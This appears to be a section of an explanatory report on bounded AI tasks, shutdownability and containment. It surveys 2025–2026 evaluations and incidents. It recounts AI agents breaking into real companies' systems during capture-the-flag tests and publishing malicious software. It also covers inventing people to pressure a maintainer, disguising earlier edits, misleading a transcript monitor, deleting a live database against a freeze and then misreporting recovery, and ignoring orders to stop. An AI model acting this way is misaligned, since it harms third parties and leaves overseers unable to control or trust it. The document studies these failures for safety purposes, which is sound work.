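ShutdownMod tests whether models obey genuine requests to stop and whether the same models ignore planted ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a wider range of behavior, with separate tests of whether the model respects restrictions and warnings, deceives users, misbehaves in realistic workplaces, or evades monitoring. OpenAI (2026) updated some of the alignment evaluations less than three weeks after publishing the card, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

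A model's good result on one test is weak evidence that it will do well on another. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was among the most obedient models in ShutdownMod, where at most 0.3% of its responses failed to stop in any setting. But in OpenAI's test with difficult or impossible tasks, it went beyond its authorized target almost half the time. The two tests used different tasks and conditions, so their results can't be compared exactly.

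Separate success rates also don't determine how often a model has all the properties at once. Suppose an AI stops on request in 99% of tests, stays within its limits in 98% and reports obstacles in 95%. If its failures overlap as much as possible, it does all three things 95% of the time. If they never overlap, it does so 92% of the time. These figures hold only if the real task resembles the tests. A much harder task could make several failures more likely at once, since an AI that is stuck has a reason to exceed its limits, leave this out of its report and keep working when asked to stop.

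## Bounded tasks that went wrong in real systems

Several developers have published reports of AI systems that were given limited tasks and did damage outside them, often in situations nobody had thought to test. The most detailed reports come from 2026, when models being tested on their hacking ability broke into computers belonging to third parties.

### Four searches for a flag

A capture-the-flag exercise is a clear example of a bounded task. An AI has to break into a practice computer, find one piece of secret text (the flag) and report it. Irregular, a security-testing firm, built such exercises for Anthropic's Claude models. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration error, they did have access, and nobody had told them which computers were off limits.

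In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which this led Claude models into the systems of real organizations. Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of work:

| Model | What led it outside | What it did there | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A plan to get its target to install harmful software | Published the software in a public registry, where 15 outside systems installed it, then entered a security firm's database | The registry removed the software within an hour, and the session later timed out |
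| Internal research model | Its practice computer shut down after 24 hours | Broke into one company's system | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own access to its target by mistake | Took control of an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its computing budget |

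Side effects were the clearest failure. The models also lacked limited optimization, since they kept going when they could have reported that they couldn't reach the flag and stopped. Mythos 5 spent most of its session trying to open an account with the registry, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed. This is a small real example of instrumental convergence, because the model looked for money as a step toward finding a line of text.

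The incidents provide little evidence about shutdownability, because nobody was watching the runs or asked the models to stop. The early Opus 4.6 tried to end the exercise itself after losing its target, but a fault in the testing software blocked the command. It tried seven more times during the run.

An AI with one task therefore needs a way to give up. Anthropic's researchers replayed the research model's run with new instructions that let it end the task without penalty if the setup was broken. The model gave up within four turns every time when the replay began at the point where its target disappeared. When the replay began later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

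### How the models read the evidence

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) judged the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of the exercise. In September the company withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

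The main evidence comes from replays in which researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the original had seen, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, while the original had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions. Early in the run, the original had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet it was using was simulated.

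In another test, researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the edit raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the registry was live on the public internet always stopped it from publishing there, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

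This is a problem for impact penalties, which depend on the AI's world model. An AI that believes its surroundings are simulated will calculate that its actions affect no one. Naiff and Goel worried that an AI might change its world model to make its plans look harmless. Mythos 5 had no impact penalty, but it formed a similarly convenient view of the world.

Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI that reads transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. A monitor that reads an agent's explanations may therefore miss bad actions that the agent has justified.

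Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the organizers had included it in the exercise. In replays, it interacted with the company's site 69% of the time. The rate fell to 23% when researchers added a notice to the site forbidding access, and to zero when the operators forbade access.

Such instructions can lose their effect as a task goes on. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% one turn after the reminder, and in 40% three turns after it. Operators therefore can't assume that a limit they state at the start will still work after a thousand steps.

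The research model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it first seemed. When researchers replayed the moment the model recognized a real company, it backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten turns, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

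### The version that accepted failure

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some impossible tasks, on which it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second version's training left these tasks out and also penalized it for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic chose it. The company now says that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake.

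This is a real example of a developer declining to accept a drawback of a safety measure, although Anthropic now doubts that the exercises had made the model lazier. In a later comparison, a version trained on more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This result is evidence that training can teach an AI to give up, at least in situations like the ones it practiced.

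Newer models also did better in simulations of the incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were fake, which was true in these tests, so it is hard to know what they would do in real ones.

### Other developers and an open internet

Irregular's testing setup caused incidents at other companies too. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said a configuration error by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a security flaw in an outside service. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026 while looking for a flag at a fictional company that shared its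 name with a real one. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. Irregular said the same problem caused these incidents and Anthropic's. The incidents add evidence about how different models behave once containment fails, but because they share a cause, they are not independent evidence of how often it fails.

A case at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a different cause, because its testers had deliberately given the models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents.

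The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and shut down every run within an hour. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within its limits. But agents also exceeded those limits in runs where they had the information they needed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. These results weaken the explanation that the models were merely confused about where they were. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they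 recognize the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Agents doing ordinary work

Agents have also caused trouble outside security tests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data, which could have made the loss permanent if he had believed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

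In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, described a clearer case of an agent failing to stop. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them anyway and kept going when she ordered it to stop from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the program there. She thought the agent had lost her original instruction when it condensed its record of a long session. Her experience supports Carey's advice that an off switch should not depend on the agent's understanding of a request.

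In another case at Meta, an engineer asked an internal agent to analyze a technical question from a company forum, and the agent also posted a public reply on its own. Bonifield (2026) reports that its advice was wrong and led to employees having unauthorized access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data. The agent caused the exposure just by giving advice, so limiting what it could change directly would not have prevented the exposure.

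### A result that a computer could check

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed the proof and a later 76,000-line version by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

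People only had to trust the checking software and confirm that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof rested on no extra assumptions. They didn't have to trust Claude's motives or read 17 million lines, because a sound checker would have rejected a false proof even from a dishonest or careless system. For a task like this, checking the product can replace trust in the agent, but only as far as the product is concerned.

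A flag is even easier to check than a proof, because the testers only have to compare it with the right answer. But checking the flag didn't protect the companies that Claude broke into while trying to get it. Checking the result protects people only if the agent can't do harm while producing it. A system that proves theorems needs a computer and a proof checker but no contact with the outside world, so its operators can isolate it. This limits what the system can reach but not how clever it is, whereas Bagiński proposes keeping an AI too weak to cause a catastrophe.

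The AI in the strawberry test would have to act on the world. Biologists could compare the two strawberries afterwards, but the comparison would not reveal whether the AI had released an organism or set up a helper elsewhere, and by then it might be too late to undo either. They could instead ask for a design and inspect it before building anything. But biology has no equivalent of Lean that would let a computer verify that a procedure works and has no other important effects. Much of the checking would consist of experiments, which carry their own risks.

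Live computer systems fall in between. An agent can work on a copy of a database, and people can inspect the changes before applying them, roughly the remedy Replit chose. The maintainer who refused the malicious code also checked it before anyone used it. This works if the copy resembles the real system and the reviewer can recognize a harmful change. AISI admits that in several of its cases the outcome depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier as a backup.

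### What the reports leave out

Case reports rarely give a failure rate, because people seldom write up the tasks that went well. In its first search, Anthropic found that models had broken into outside systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI's count comes from one model on one hard exercise with an open internet connection, while Anthropic's covers many exercises and models. The operators of a single task would need the failure rate for their own AI under their own conditions, and neither figure provides it.

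The number of known incidents depends on who searches for them. Anthropic began its search after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the first two affected organizations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. That search missed the fourth incident. A later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Google learned of its three cases in late July but felt they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported them. The OECD's incident database has two entries for the Meta case. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026)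 classifies it as harm to property. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure, and rejects "misconfigurations" as an excuse.

Outsiders can confirm some of the facts. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, describes how a member of an online group worked out which package Mythos 5 had uploaded. The causes are harder for them to check because the developer holds the transcripts and models. Anthropic changed its explanation within six weeks. It has since given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate the four incidents.

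Outside reviews have limits too. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it redacted nothing. The records reviewers examine may also be unreliable. In its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.
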